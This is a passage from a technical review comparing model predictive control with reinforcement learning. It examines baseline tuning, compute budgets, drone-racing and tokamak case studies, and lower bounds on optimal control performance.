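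The people who know how to tune an engineered controller often work in a different field from those who train policies. Reiter and colleagues describe how MPC and RL came out of separate communities with different requirements. A researcher who has spent a year on a policy may know the baseline only from a textbook or a software package, and may feel that copying the other community's usual practice is fair.

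Akki and Chen (2025), in *Benchmarking Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning Based Control*, compared the two methods on a simulated four-legged robot, using the same walking task and speed for both. For RL, they describe an Optuna search over training settings such as the learning rate. For MPC, they describe adding the robot to an existing software package but mention no similar search over the weights in its cost function. MPC recovered from larger pushes, but where RL did better, such as in energy use, the difference may partly reflect the search.

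A baseline can also be unfairly strong. In *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026), a model-based controller for a simulated underwater vehicle tracked a pipeline with an error of 0.146 metres, almost level with PPO's 0.142, and needed no training. But the controller used the simulator's exact equations of motion, which no engineer would have for a real vehicle.

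### Twelve tries each

Dao, Nguyen and Le (2026) compared engineered controllers with one another in *How Tuning, Reference Preview, Actuator Modeling, and Fallback Policies Change Quadrotor Controller Comparisons*, which made it clearer how much tuning can change a ranking. Their simulated quadrotor flew figures of eight while a six-second push disturbed it. They started each controller with inherited settings, then tuned it by choosing from the same number of candidate settings, which they tested on separate practice flights.

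Besides PID and MPC, the study included two other controllers. The linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) is the many-variable version of the boat's optimal rule. The sliding-mode controller pushes back with a limited force whenever a weighted sum of position and velocity error moves away from zero. The table gives the average position error in metres. The last column comes from 50 new flights with different random conditions.

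| Controller | Inherited settings | Best of 12 | Best of 48, new flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding-mode | 1.105 | 0.115 | 0.128 |
| PID | 0.372 | 0.226 | 0.223 |
| LQR | 0.300 | 0.238 | 0.235 |
| MPC | 0.396 | 0.377 | 0.351 |

Trying twelve candidate gain settings moved the sliding-mode controller from last place to first. A learned policy with an error of 0.2 metres could have been reported as a fivefold improvement over sliding-mode control or as worse than it, depending on whether the researchers had spent an afternoon tuning the controller's gains.

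The sliding-mode controller's new first place is less secure than it looks, because Dao and colleagues had searched one of its gains over a wider range than the others. When they restricted that gain to the common range, the controller's error on the new flights rose to 0.228 metres, indistinguishable from PID's 0.231 with the same number of candidates. Giving each controller the same number of tries is therefore not enough for a fair comparison, because the range of settings searched also matters.

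MPC's poor result had a different cause. Dao and colleagues withheld the upcoming path from it to match the information available to the other controllers, so at every step it planned as if the target would stand still. On the new flights, giving MPC the path reduced its error from 0.385 to 0.301 metres with no tuning, whereas trying 48 candidate tunings without the path reduced it only to 0.351. As with the geometric controller, adding information about the path helped more than improving the gains. A learned policy that receives future target points should be compared with an MPC controller that also receives them.

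### What equal tuning effort can mean

No single unit of effort suits both a controller with eight gains and a neural network with 275,717 parameters. Kunapuli and colleagues trained their policy on 200 million simulated steps in about half an hour on one graphics processor. Using that many steps to tune eight gains would be possible, but most would be wasted because the results would stop improving long before the end. A few hundred trials can be enough to tune the gains, but would leave a neural network almost untrained. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) notes that tuning a fixed controller structure often needs much less data than general-purpose RL because there are fewer parameters to find.

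A better standard is to tune each side until further tuning stops helping, and to publish the results at each stage. Dao and colleagues tuned with budgets of 12, 24 and 48 candidates. The ranking stayed the same, and no controller improved by more than about 0.02 metres after the first 12. This is good evidence that tuning had stopped helping much within the ranges they searched, though a wider range might still give better results.

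The search range also needs checking, because a gain that ends at the edge of its range would usually have gone past it in a wider search. In *An LLM-Driven Workflow for Automated Process Control Strategy Generation and Tuning* (2026), an automatic search reduced a baseline's tracking objective by about 26.5 per cent, but one of the gains ended at its upper limit. The tuned baseline also moved the actuators more, so an objective that penalised wear might have favoured different gains.

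Parameter counts also leave out human effort. Kunapuli and colleagues found that their policy needed a reward whose position tolerance tightened from 0.8 to 0.1 during training. Someone had to discover that, and the controller's eight gains don't show whether it received as much attention. A paper can at least report what its authors tried on each side, including the structures and rewards they abandoned. It should also identify who tuned the baseline, because a specialist may see at once that a controller lacks a part it needs.

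Tuning a controller can't make up for a missing component. The geometric controller in Dao and colleagues' study had no integral term, so it could not fully cancel a steady push. After tuning, its error on the new flights was still 0.341 metres, about 50 per cent more than PID's. The researchers warn against reading this as a limit of geometric control in general.

### Tuning by search and by language model

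Automatic tuning is decades old, but a standard method does not guarantee a good baseline. Shu, Chen and Li (*Numbers Beat Words*, 2026) compared several tuning methods against open-weight language models. On a simulated chemical reactor with one control loop, they used relay tuning, which makes the loop oscillate and calculates the gains from the size and period of the oscillation. The tuned loop's tracking error was 0.106, close to the best value they could find, 0.102. A language model that proposed gains and saw the results reached 0.162.

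The second system had four connected water tanks and two pumps. Each pump mainly affected the level that the other was meant to control. One level had to rise while the other fell. The score combined tracking error with pump movement, so lower is better.

| Method | Cost |
|---|---|
| No control at all | 22.7 |
| Relay tuning, one loop at a time | 28.6 |
| Language model without knowledge of the process | 29.7 |
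| Language model told how the pumps interact | 16.9 |
| The same, then refined by a numerical search | 12.0 |
| Virtual reference feedback tuning, then refined | 11.1 |

A learned policy with a cost of 20 would beat the relay-tuned controller by 30 per cent here and still be much worse than a well-tuned controller. Doing nothing would also beat the relay-tuned controller, so a "no control" row is an easy and useful check on any baseline.

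The winning method, virtual reference feedback tuning, fits the gains to data from one recorded experiment, without a model of the process. The language model's success was also less impressive than it first appeared, because Shu and colleagues found that an example in their prompt, meant only to show the answer format, already pointed towards the right kind of solution. Without that example, the model still beat the simple methods but no longer reliably reached the same solution.

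Other projects leave the numerical search to conventional software. In *GA-Agent* (2026), a language model sets the ranges and priorities for a genetic algorithm, which searches for PID gains by repeatedly selecting the best candidates and varying them. The model then uses the outcome to revise the set-up. This division of labour seems sensible given Shu and colleagues' results.

Language models can now also write the whole controller. Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem (2026), in *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents*, gave coding agents 13 simulated fluid-control tasks, such as reducing drag in a turbulent channel. The agents wrote, tested and revised explicit rules, with the same observations, reward and number of simulated steps as RL, counting steps from abandoned tests. The best rule beat the best RL policy on eight tasks, matched it on two and lost on three. In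 one channel task, it reduced drag by almost 40 per cent, compared with about 30 per cent for RL. The main agent cost an average of $11.90 per task, so a lack of engineering time is no longer a good reason for a weak baseline.

*ControlHarbor* (Wei, Ali and colleagues, 2026) set a harder test with simulated walking robots. Three language models had one hour to write a controller that used no neural networks. To pass, the controller had to reach a target distance and earn at least 90 per cent of an RL policy's average reward.

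| Robot | RL policy's reward | Best written controller | Sessions that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopper | 3,532 | 3,450 | 1 of 9 |
| Two-legged walker | 4,701 | 5,265 | 3 of 9 |
| Humanoid | 5,579 | 6,315 | 3 of 9 |

A strong engineered baseline existed in each case, but most one-hour attempts failed to find it. A researcher who stopped after one attempt would probably have reported a win for RL. Engineered controllers could also do better than an hour of work from scratch suggested. On a faster humanoid walking task, two of ten sessions succeeded from scratch, but seven of nine succeeded when the model could start from a controller that had passed an easier version.

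High reward did not make the written controllers robust. When Wei and colleagues weakened the motors by 20 per cent, all three successful humanoid controllers fell in every trial, whereas the RL policy passed about 62 per cent of its trials. When the task required robustness as well as reward, two of nine sessions produced a controller that passed, while an RL policy trained with randomised physics and pushes did not pass. Under stronger pushes of 100 newtons, however, another RL policy passed 95 per cent of trials and the best written controller passed 67.5 per cent.

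In this study, RL rather than the written controllers may have had too little tuning. Each RL policy came from a single training run, and the humanoid's lasted 1.8 million steps. That policy never reached the written controllers' fastest walking speed, but a longer or better-tuned run might have.

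## Did both sides have enough computing power?

A controller's score depends on both its design and the computation used to train or run it. A policy usually improves with longer training, and an MPC controller usually improves with more time per decision. If one side gets plenty of computation and the other very little, the result may reflect that difference more than the difference between the methods.

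### Three compute budgets

The preparation budget covers everything done before the controller runs, such as training a policy, tuning gains or fitting a model. The decision budget covers the processing between a measurement and the resulting command. The design budget covers the engineers' search over algorithms, rewards, networks and controller structures, including the ones they abandoned.

The racing policy of Fuchs and colleagues took up to 73 hours to prepare on a desktop computer and four game consoles, and it needed about 0.35 milliseconds to compute each command. The computation used to design it is harder to determine, as it usually is. The 73 hours don't include earlier attempts with PPO and imitation of human drivers. The researchers kept most of the final algorithm's default settings, because the consoles ran the game only in real time and an extensive search would have taken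 too long.

MPC does most of its computation while making decisions, and a learned policy does most of its computation during preparation, but the division isn't strict. Reiter and colleagues describe "explicit MPC", in which engineers compute the best command for every state in advance, though this is usually practical only for small problems. Some learned policies also plan ahead while they run.

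### How a deadline weakens MPC

An MPC controller has to finish its optimisation before the next command is due. Lee points out that estimating the state, checking constraints and communicating with the machine also take up some of that time. In *Dynamics-Informed Adaptive Offline RL for Real-Time Tokamak Plasma Control*, Sonker, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to regulate the plasma in DIII-D, a tokamak (a ring-shaped fusion machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields). DIII-D's control interval is 20 milliseconds, and collecting and reconstructing the measurements takes 8 to 11 milliseconds, so an MPC controller would have at most 12 milliseconds left.

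If the optimisation takes longer than the time available, engineers have to simplify it, and each simplification can make the commands worse:

- They can shorten the prediction horizon. A racing car might then start braking too late for a hairpin.
- They can use a coarser model, for example one without tyre slip or motor lag. The plan is then optimal for a slightly different machine.
- They can stop the solver early. A solver improves its plan in rounds, and an extreme version called real-time iteration does only one round per control step, starting from the previous plan. *Residual MPC* (2025) notes that a single round can be enough for stable control of a fast system, so this saving sometimes costs very little.
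- They can accept the first plan the solver settles on. For nonlinear problems this is generally a local optimum, better than similar plans but not necessarily the best overall. A car may pass an obstacle on the left when the right would have been faster. With more time, the solver could start from several different guesses.

A controller must meet its deadline even on its slowest decision, and solving times can vary a lot. *An Integrated Architecture for Data-Efficient Real-Time Neural Imitation* (2026) reports an MPC controller that swings a pendulum upright. It needed 114 milliseconds on average but 733 at worst, so it could reliably send only 1.36 commands a second. A neural network trained to imitate it took 4.8 milliseconds on average and 10.6 at worst on a laptop processor (an Intel Core i7-9850H), and never more than a millisecond on a small graphics processor. The network was fast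 because the researchers had already done the optimisation when they generated its training data. Its speed did not come from RL, so a policy's speed is not evidence that RL found a better way to control the system.

A trained network does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for every command. Reiter and colleagues note that engineers can therefore put a tight limit on its computing time, whereas the solving time of nonlinear MPC often has no guaranteed limit. But because the network is prepared in advance, a change in the objective or the machine may require new training. With MPC, an engineer can often edit the model or the cost function instead.

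### One more step of look-ahead

The boat example shows how much a short horizon can matter. Suppose an MPC controller steers the boat with a terminal cost of zero and a horizon that includes the current step.

With a horizon of 1, the controller minimises x² + u². The deviation x is already fixed, so the sum is smallest when u = 0. The controller therefore never corrects the deviation, and the boat keeps drifting away.

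With a horizon of 2, the next deviation, x + u, also counts. The command at the second step can only add cost within the plan, so it is zero, and the controller minimises

x² + u² + (x + u)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives u = −0.5x, so k = 0.5.

With a horizon of 3, two steps remain after the current one. The calculation for horizon 2 shows what they cost. Starting from a deviation y, the controller corrects half of it, for a total of y² + (y/2)² + (y/2)² = 1.5y². It therefore minimises

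x² + u² + 1.5(x + u)²

which gives u = −0.6x. The formula for the average cost, (1 + k²)/(2k − k²), then gives the results below. The learned policy averages 1.65 throughout.

| Horizon | k | MPC's average cost | Learned policy compared with MPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | grows without limit | far better |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.667 | 1% better |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.619 | 2% worse |
| 4 | 0.615 | 1.618 | 2% worse |

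The learned policy beats MPC when MPC looks two steps ahead but loses when MPC looks three steps ahead. Two researchers could therefore truthfully report opposite results if one had a computer that could manage only two steps and the other had a slightly faster one.

A better terminal cost would have the same effect. If the controller adds 1.618 times the square of the next deviation, which is the true cost of everything that follows, a horizon of 1 gives the best possible rule. Real systems rarely have such a formula, but researchers can train a network to estimate the terminal cost.

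### When does training pay for itself?

If both controllers meet the deadline and perform equally well, we can ask when the policy has saved as much computing time as its training took:

break-even number of decisions = training time / (MPC's time per decision − policy's time per decision)

If an MPC controller for the same car needed 10 milliseconds per command, the racing policy, which needs 0.35 milliseconds, would save 9.65 milliseconds each time. It would make up for its 73 hours (262,800 seconds) of training after about 27 million commands, or 126 hours of driving at 60 commands a second. The result depends heavily on the assumed 10 milliseconds. If the MPC controller needed only 2 milliseconds, the policy would break even after about 737 hours of driving.

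This calculation counts an hour on any machine equally, although training used four consoles and a graphics card, while the policy ran on an ordinary processor. The consoles also ran in real time, so much of the 73 hours was driving time that a faster simulator would have shortened. MPC would have taken preparation too, since the game did not expose its equations and someone would have had to build a model of the car. The policy worked for only one combination of car and track, so each new combination would require more training.

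Saving computing time is also useful only if the processor has other work to do or a cheaper processor could then do the job. For the tokamak, Sonker and colleagues report 23 hours of training for the policy and its supporting networks. The policy then takes 0.29 milliseconds per command, compared with 42 milliseconds for their best MPC controller. At that rate, the policy must issue about two million commands, enough for 11 hours of plasma, to save as much time as its training took. An experiment on DIII-D lasts only four or five seconds, so this would take 8,000 to 10,000 experiments. The project's dataset holds about 16,000, collected over more than a decade. The good reason to train this policy is therefore that the MPC controller is too slow to run on the machine, rather than that the policy saves processor time.

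### Performance against compute

A policy is "better in real time" if it beats the best MPC controller that meets the deadline on the available hardware. It is "better at any computing time" if it still beats MPC when MPC has as much time as it can use. A single comparison at the deadline can support only the first claim. To test the second, researchers need to plot MPC's performance against its computing time well past the deadline, say to 10 and 100 times that limit.

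Most simulators can be paused while the solver computes, so it is easy to give the solver enough time. Fuchs and colleagues, however, could not pause Gran Turismo Sport.

Sonker and colleagues published part of such a curve. Their MPC controller used the cross-entropy method, which tries a set of random command sequences on a model, then samples new ones similar to the best. They varied the number of sequences and the horizon. The table gives the average return (total reward) in simulation for tracking the plasma's rotation and for tracking its electron temperature. Values closer to zero are better.

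| Controller | Time per command (ms) | Rotation | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 0.29 | −298.5 | −148.6 |
| Simpler learned policy | 0.08 | −383.2 | −183.8 |
| MPC, 16 sequences, 2 steps | 14.9 | −358.4 | −203.8 |
| MPC, 32 sequences, 2 steps | 16.5 | −371.7 | −198.5 |
| MPC, 96 sequences, 2 steps | 22.4 | −366.5 | −203.9 |
| MPC, 64 sequences, 3 steps | 28.3 | −366.0 | −168.4 |
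| MPC, 32 sequences, 5 steps | 42.0 | −304.0 | −159.7 |

None of the MPC controllers can make a decision within the 9 to 12 milliseconds that DIII-D allows, so the policy is clearly better in real time. The evidence that it is better regardless of computing time is weak. On rotation, it beat the best MPC controller by 5.5 points, but each score had a standard error of about 18. MPC was also still improving at the longest computing time tested. That was 0.042 seconds, well short of ten times the real-time budget (roughly 0.1 seconds) or a hundred times (roughly 1 second).

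The curve also suggests that MPC was limited more by its short horizon than by the number of sequences it tried. At two steps, using six times as many sequences made no clear difference. Extending the horizon to five steps, still only a tenth of a second, brought the rotation result almost level with the policy's, even with just 32 sequences.

If a baseline matches the policy when given 10 times its computing budget, the policy's advantage came from the deadline, and faster hardware or software could remove it. If the baseline is still worse at 100 times the budget and its performance has leveled off, the cause is probably something else, such as the model or the objective.

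Which claim matters depends on how it will be used. A physicist controlling DIII-D with its present computers needs to know what works in real time. Someone who says that RL has discovered a better way to control plasma needs a comparison that doesn't limit computing power. So does an engineer choosing a method for a machine that will have much faster processors.

Sometimes the two claims are practically the same. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares building controllers that send a new command every 15 minutes. On one core of a server processor (an AMD EPYC 9454), the policy took 22 microseconds per command and MPC took 4.0 to 4.3 seconds. The policy was almost 200,000 times faster, but that doesn't show which one controlled the building better. MPC never took more than 6.3 seconds per command, because the researchers had limited each run of the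 solver to 2 seconds. They could have allowed each run 100 times as long and still met the 15-minute deadline.

At the other extreme, *Model predictive control for laser thermal processing* (2026) describes a laser heating controller that takes about 331 control intervals to choose one command. It can't run in real time even with 100 times the computing budget, and the paper presents it as a tool for offline design and validation. Such a controller is still a useful baseline in simulation, because it is much stronger than a version cut down to run in real time.

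### How fast can MPC run?

A model predictive control (MPC) baseline may be slow only because of its software. *Closing the Regenerative-Energy Gap in Learned Path Following* (Sabaa and Emam, 2026) compared a learned policy with two versions of an MPC controller on a simulated electric car that had to follow a path. Both versions solve the same optimisation problem, and the deadline was 100 milliseconds.

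| Controller | Average time (ms) | Slowest step (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| MPC, interpreted code | 117.6 | 164.5 |
| MPC, compiled code | 16.3 | 30.6 |
| Learned policy | 0.407 | not given |

The policy was 289 times faster than the interpreted MPC code, which missed its deadline, and 40 times faster than the compiled code, which had at least 69 milliseconds to spare at every step. Sabaa and Emam reported the smaller figure as their speed-up and acknowledged that it weakens the computational case for the policy. They had capped the solver at 20 iterations to save time, but could probably have raised that cap with compiled code.

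Graphics processors can speed up MPC much further because they do thousands of calculations at once. The most common approach in robotics is model predictive path integral control (MPPI), which simulates thousands of slightly different command sequences in parallel and combines them into one plan, giving more weight to those that score better. According to *CUDAMPC* (Akbari and Greeff, 2026), MPPI can penalize constraint violations but can't rule them out, and it needs more samples as the number of commands or the horizon grows.

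Their own solver, CUDAMPC, enforces constraints and uses derivatives to improve the plan. Conventional solvers work through the horizon step by step, which is hard to do in parallel. CUDAMPC cuts the horizon into blocks, works on them all at once and repeatedly makes neighbouring blocks agree where they meet. It also keeps intermediate results in the processor's fastest memory. In a parking task, it planned 100 seconds ahead within a control interval of 0.1 seconds. Across six robotics tasks, it ran in real time with horizons 10 to 100 times longer than solvers on ordinary processors could handle.

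For a swarm of ten robots, acados and CasADi, two widely used packages for ordinary processors, took 3.5 and 4.5 seconds per solve and found no plan that satisfied the constraints. CUDAMPC coordinated the swarm in real time without collisions. If a policy were compared only with acados and CasADi on this task, beating them would not show that it could beat a working controller.

The programming matters as much as the processor. CUDAMPC was up to 965 times faster than versions of the same algorithm written in general machine-learning software, so "MPC on a graphics processor" is not a precise enough description of a baseline. Some machines also cannot carry a powerful graphics processor. The MonoRace drone's network ran on its flight-control chip, so an MPC controller on a desktop graphics card would not be a fair real-time opponent for it, but would be a good test of whether the policy is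 better regardless of computing power.

Policies can also use extra computation to make decisions. TD-MPC2, an RL algorithm, learns both a policy and a model of the system, then plans with MPPI at every step to improve the policy's suggestions. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) reports that TD-MPC2's average score on eight simulated control tasks was 657 with this planning and 367 without it. If such a system is described as "the learned policy", its decision budget should include the planning.

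The same paper shows why it matters whether computation is measured in model evaluations or in time. MPPI needed 9,216 model evaluations per decision (512 sequences × 3 steps × 6 rounds). Spieler and Behnke's planner, Dream-MPC, needed only 15 because it used derivatives to improve five sequences from the policy. Yet on a simple task, swinging up a two-link pendulum, the two planners took 18.8 and 18.2 milliseconds with the same trained model and a high-end graphics card (an Nvidia RTX 4090). The card evaluated MPPI's sequences in parallel, so about 600 times as many evaluations took hardly any extra time. On a small processor, the difference in time could be much larger.

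Giving Dream-MPC more computation, through longer planning horizons or extra rounds of optimisation, made it perform worse on some tasks, possibly because errors in the learned model grow as it predicts further ahead. In a task where a robot arm presses a button, the policy alone always succeeded, but adding planning cut the success rate to 67 per cent. These figures are rough because they come from only three trained models. Still, a baseline's largest computing budget may not be its best, so a fair comparison uses the budget that performs best within the deadline.

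### Policies judged too early

Too little computation can also make a learned policy look bad. Fuchs and colleagues trained three policies from different seeds on their first combination of car and track, which first beat the fastest human after 56 to 73 hours of training. If training had stopped after two days, all three policies would have been slower than the human record, and the researchers might have concluded that RL could not match the best drivers.

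Akki and Chen trained their four-legged robot's policy for 1 million steps, while Kunapuli and colleagues trained a drone's policy for 200 million. The tasks and algorithms' settings differ, so these numbers alone don't prove that the robot's policy needed more training. Its MPC opponent may also have had too little computation. It used predictive sampling, a simple method that tries random command sequences and keeps the best, and the paper gives neither its solving time nor its results with other budgets. The comparison therefore doesn't show how either method would perform with enough computation.

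A policy can also be the weak baseline for another learned system. *Beyond Conservative Automated Driving in Multi-Agent Scenarios via Coupled Model Predictive Control* (2026) tests a hybrid in which RL chooses a car's speed and MPC does the low-level control. The hybrid did better than pure RL, but the pure RL policy's training loss, the error that training is meant to reduce, was still high after 2.5 million steps. The paper interprets this as a sign that learning everything at once is harder. That is plausible, but the policy may also have needed a longer run. Google raised a similar objection when critics re-tested its chip-placement method with less computation.

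Reiter and colleagues found that MPC did better than RL in most comparisons where the model was known. But in two of those studies, the difference in cost was less than 4 per cent, and stopping the training early could easily produce a gap that small.

The obvious check is to plot the policy's score on the evaluation metric against training time, for several seeds, and to keep training until the curve is flat. If the score is still rising when training stops, a policy that lost to the baseline might have won with more training. A flat curve makes the loss more convincing, but another algorithm might have kept improving. In early attempts by Fuchs and colleagues, PPO stopped improving at lap times much slower than those their final algorithm reached.

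## Why can a learned policy beat an optimiser, and how close is it to the best possible?

An optimiser with the true model, the true objective and unlimited time cannot do worse than a learned policy that receives the same measurements, because its search includes every rule the policy could have learned. On the boat, for example, no neural network can average less than 1.618. When researchers report that a learned policy beat "optimal control", as they regularly do, the optimiser must have had an inaccurate model, a different objective, too little time or worse measurements than the policy.

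### What can go wrong for an optimiser

- **The model is wrong.** Suppose the boat's rudder is twice as effective as the engineer believes, so the real boat follows x(t+1) = x(t) + 2u(t) + w(t). The engineer's rule, u = −0.618x, then averages 1.464, while the best rule for the real boat averages 1.207. A policy trained on the real boat could win by up to 18 per cent.
- **The objective is a substitute.** Engineers often minimise something easier than lap time, such as the distance from a planned path.
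- **The horizon is too short**, as it was when the boat's MPC controller looked only two steps ahead.
- **The solver stops at a local optimum.** Romero, Aljalbout and colleagues (2023), in *Actor-Critic Model Predictive Control*, give the example of a drone that has to descend quickly. The fastest way is to tip over and thrust towards the ground, but many methods get stuck on a worse solution, which is to cut the thrust and fall.
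- **The plan ignores uncertainty.** Reiter and colleagues describe how MPC replaces a random system with a deterministic approximation. This does no harm on the boat, where the noise doesn't change the best command. It can be disastrous for a drone whose plan passes a centimetre from the edge of a gate.

A learned policy can have the same faults as an optimiser, and it performs better when its faults do less harm. Its simulator may be wrong, its reward is usually a substitute for the evaluation metric, and its training can end at a local optimum.

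### Three ways to race a drone

Song, Romero and colleagues (2023), in *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, tried to find out why RL does so well in drone racing. Their main track, Split-S, has seven gates, including two stacked vertically, so the drone has to fly through the upper one and immediately dive back through the lower one. They compared three methods:

- **Trajectory tracking.** A solver spends hours computing the fastest possible flight in advance. During the race, an MPC controller minimises the squared difference between the drone's state and the planned state at that moment.
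- **Contouring control.** This method, which *Model Predictive Contouring Control for Time-Optimal Quadrotor Flight* (2021) developed for drones, keeps the planned path but drops the timetable. The MPC controller maximises progress along the path, minus a penalty for straying from it. The path only has to be a smooth curve, not one the drone could follow exactly.
- **RL.** The policy has no planned path. At each step its reward is the reduction in its distance to the centre of the next gate, minus a small penalty for rotating. A crash costs 10 points and finishing earns 10.

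The researchers prepared all three methods on the same "nominal" model, which treats the drone as a simple rigid body. For RL, they could also vary the thrust and drag during training. They then tested each method from 50 random starting positions in two simulators, with a 40-millisecond delay. One simulator used the nominal model with random changes to thrust and drag, and the other computed the airflow around the rotor blades in detail. Finally, they flew a real drone.

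| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal simulator | 4.92 s, 44% success | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Realistic simulator | 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

Where the model was nearly right, both optimal-control methods flew faster laps than RL but crashed much more often. The fastest trajectory uses all the available thrust, which leaves none to correct a deviation. Average lap times don't reflect the crashes, because a crashed drone has no lap time.

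Engineers could make the optimal controllers safer by slowing them down. In earlier work on the real drone, trajectory tracking with a lower thrust limit succeeded every time but took 6.12 seconds per lap. Contouring control took 5.8 seconds after an expert had tuned it at the track. The RL policy needed neither a lower thrust limit nor expert tuning at the track.

### Better objective or better optimisation?

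Song and colleagues then ran two experiments to separate the objective from the method of optimising it.

In the first experiment, RL and MPC had the same objective, which was to follow the fastest trajectory with the same quadratic cost. RL had a larger tracking error than MPC in both simulators, even after its training had converged, so it was not the better optimiser. Both methods flew the nominal drone at the optimal lap time of about 4.9 seconds, and both failed with realistic physics.

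The second experiment compared two policies trained with the same RL algorithm and no domain randomisation, differing only in their objective. The policy trained to follow the trajectory failed in the realistic simulator, while the one trained to make progress through the gates left more room at the edges and passed every gate.

| | Objective: follow the trajectory | Objective: progress through the gates |
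|---|---|---|
| MPC | Fails with realistic physics | Not tested |
| RL | Fails with realistic physics | Passes every gate |

The paper concludes that RL won because it "optimizes a better objective". The experiments support this conclusion for RL, but they didn't test MPC with the same objective, so they leave open whether it could have won too. Song and colleagues say that classic optimal-control methods cannot optimise gate progress because it is nonlinear and nonconvex. But Romero and colleagues point out that sampling-based MPC, such as MPPI, doesn't need a smooth objective. It might have failed for another reason, such as too short a horizon, but that would be a different explanation for RL's advantage.

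### Against three champions

In the same project, an RL policy raced against three professional drone pilots. Marvin Schaepper had been Swiss champion three times, Alex Vanover had taken the Drone Racing League's world title in 2019, and Thomas Bitmatta had two wins in MultiGP's international World Cup. Schaepper designed the track, and the pilots had a week to practise on it. They could fly the same model of drone as the policy or similar drones of their own. The policy, which had trained for ten minutes on a workstation, set the fastest laps and was more consistent than any of the pilots.

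Song and colleagues plot the lap times but don't print the numbers, so their text ranks the policy and the pilots without giving the margins between them. Readers can work out the fastest times from the project's dataset, *Reaching the limit in autonomous racing* (2023), which contains the recorded flight paths of the best laps by the policy and each pilot.

The policy also had better information than the pilots. A motion-capture system with 36 cameras measured the drone's position 400 times a second, and the policy reacted with less delay than the pilots did. It flew a shorter path, closer to the gates, which the researchers attribute partly to those measurements. MonoRace's win in Abu Dhabi is better evidence that a policy can beat champions when both have similar information.

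### A stronger optimal controller on the same track

Both optimal-control methods followed something computed in advance. Their defeat therefore says little about optimal control that is free to choose its own path. Krinner, Romero and colleagues (2024), in *MPCC++*, built a better contouring controller and flew it on the same track with the same model of drone. They made three changes:

- They surrounded the path with a tunnel that narrows at each gate. The controller can fly anywhere inside it, so it has less reason to stay near the centre line.
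- They corrected the model with measurements of air forces from real flights on the track.
- They tuned the controller's eight settings automatically, over 600 trials of three laps each. The score was the average lap time plus a penalty for steps at which the solver failed.

| Controller on the real drone | Lap time (s) | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Old contouring control, tuned automatically | 5.67 ± 1.06 | 59.3% |
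| MPCC++, nominal model | 5.41 ± 0.14 | 100% |
| MPCC++, corrected model | 5.38 ± 0.26 | 100% |
| RL, from Song and colleagues | 5.35 ± 0.15 | 85% |

RL's speed advantage shrank to 0.03 seconds, far less than the normal variation between laps, and MPCC++ never crashed. The tunnel seems to explain most of the improvement. Automatic tuning did not make the old controller competitive, and correcting the model gained only another 0.03 seconds. MPCC++ could cut the corners of the gates, whereas the RL policy's reward drew it towards their centres, so gate progress is also an imperfect substitute for lap time.

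The comparison isn't perfectly even. Krinner and colleagues reused the published RL results rather than flying the policy again, and their corrected model used data from the test track. They also say that MPCC++ took considerably more engineering than RL and much longer to tune, because its solver couldn't run many simulations in parallel on a graphics processor. RL may still take less work to reach this performance.

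In drone racing, RL beat two controllers that depended on a planned path, then roughly tied on speed with a better-designed controller. For drone racing, this evidence supports a narrower claim than the one in *Race to Recovery* (2026), which describes RL as "outperforming both expert humans and state-of-the-art MPC" across racing and drifting.

### An optimiser inside the policy

Engineers can combine a learned policy with an optimiser. In the actor-critic MPC of Romero and colleagues, a neural network takes the drone's state and the next gates as input and outputs the weights of a cost function. A small MPC controller then optimises the commands for that cost over a very short horizon. The researchers can calculate how a change in the weights would change the command, so RL can train the network through the solver.

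This design addresses several of the optimiser's faults. RL supplies the task objective and learns about the long-term future, while MPC supplies the physics and the motor limits. The table compares the design with plain RL. The wind and starting-position tests took place in simulation, on two simpler tracks.

| | Plain RL | Actor-critic MPC |
|---|---|---|
| Real lap time on Split-S | 5.39 s | 5.40 s |
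| Real success rate on Split-S | 85.7% | 87.5% |
| Success in a strong gust, with no wind in training | 6.5% | 83.3% |
| Success from a wider range of starting positions | 74.8% | 90.4% |
| Training time | 21 minutes | 11.5 hours |
| Time per command | 0.5 ms | 13.5 ms |

The combination was no faster on the real track, so its benefit was robustness. Having a model was not enough by itself, because a conventional trajectory-tracking MPC controller also uses one and never got through the gust, which pushed with a force of 1.5 times the drone's weight.

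The network's weights seem to act as a terminal cost. In a simpler hovering task, Romero and colleagues could predict the weights accurately from the slope and curvature of the policy's estimate of future reward.

The extra training time may not remain necessary. *CA-AC-MPC* (Buo, Cammarota and colleagues, 2026) moved the optimisation to a graphics processor and greatly reduced both training time and the time needed to compute each command, with the same control performance in simulated racing.

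### How to bound the best possible result

To find out how far a policy is from the best possible, we need a lower limit, a cost that no controller can go below. There are several ways to get one, each valid only under certain conditions.

A **closed-form solution**, such as the boat's 1.618, is exact if the system is linear, the cost is quadratic and nothing restricts the commands.

A **relaxed problem** is the original problem made easier by removing a restriction. If the boat's rudder could turn only a little, the best average would be higher than 1.618 and harder to calculate, but 1.618 would still be a valid lower limit. The easier problem has to permit everything the real system can do. For example, treating a drone as a point that can thrust in any direction seems safe, but also leaving out air resistance is not, because air resistance helps a drone brake.

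Relaxation also helps with discrete choices. Branch and bound splits a problem into cases and discards a case when even the best solution to its relaxed version is worse than one already found. *Benchmarking Learning-Based Formula 1 Race Strategies* (2025) uses this method to minimise total race time over lap-by-lap strategy decisions. The computation takes between 50 seconds and five minutes on a laptop. The answer is optimal only if the solver bounds every discarded case correctly.

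**Offline trajectory optimisation** gives a valid limit on performance if the model matches the test exactly, the solver has found the global optimum and nothing in the test is random. In random wind, for example, a favourable gust could help a drone beat its "optimal" time.

Song and colleagues calculated an optimal lap for a more powerful racing drone, and their policy came close to it over 15 real laps. They warn that the calculation used an approximate model and that the real drone might be unable to fly the lap, so the true optimum could be slower or faster. The comparison is cleaner in the nominal simulator, where RL took 5.14 seconds, about 5 per cent longer than the optimal 4.9.

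### Letting the optimiser see the future

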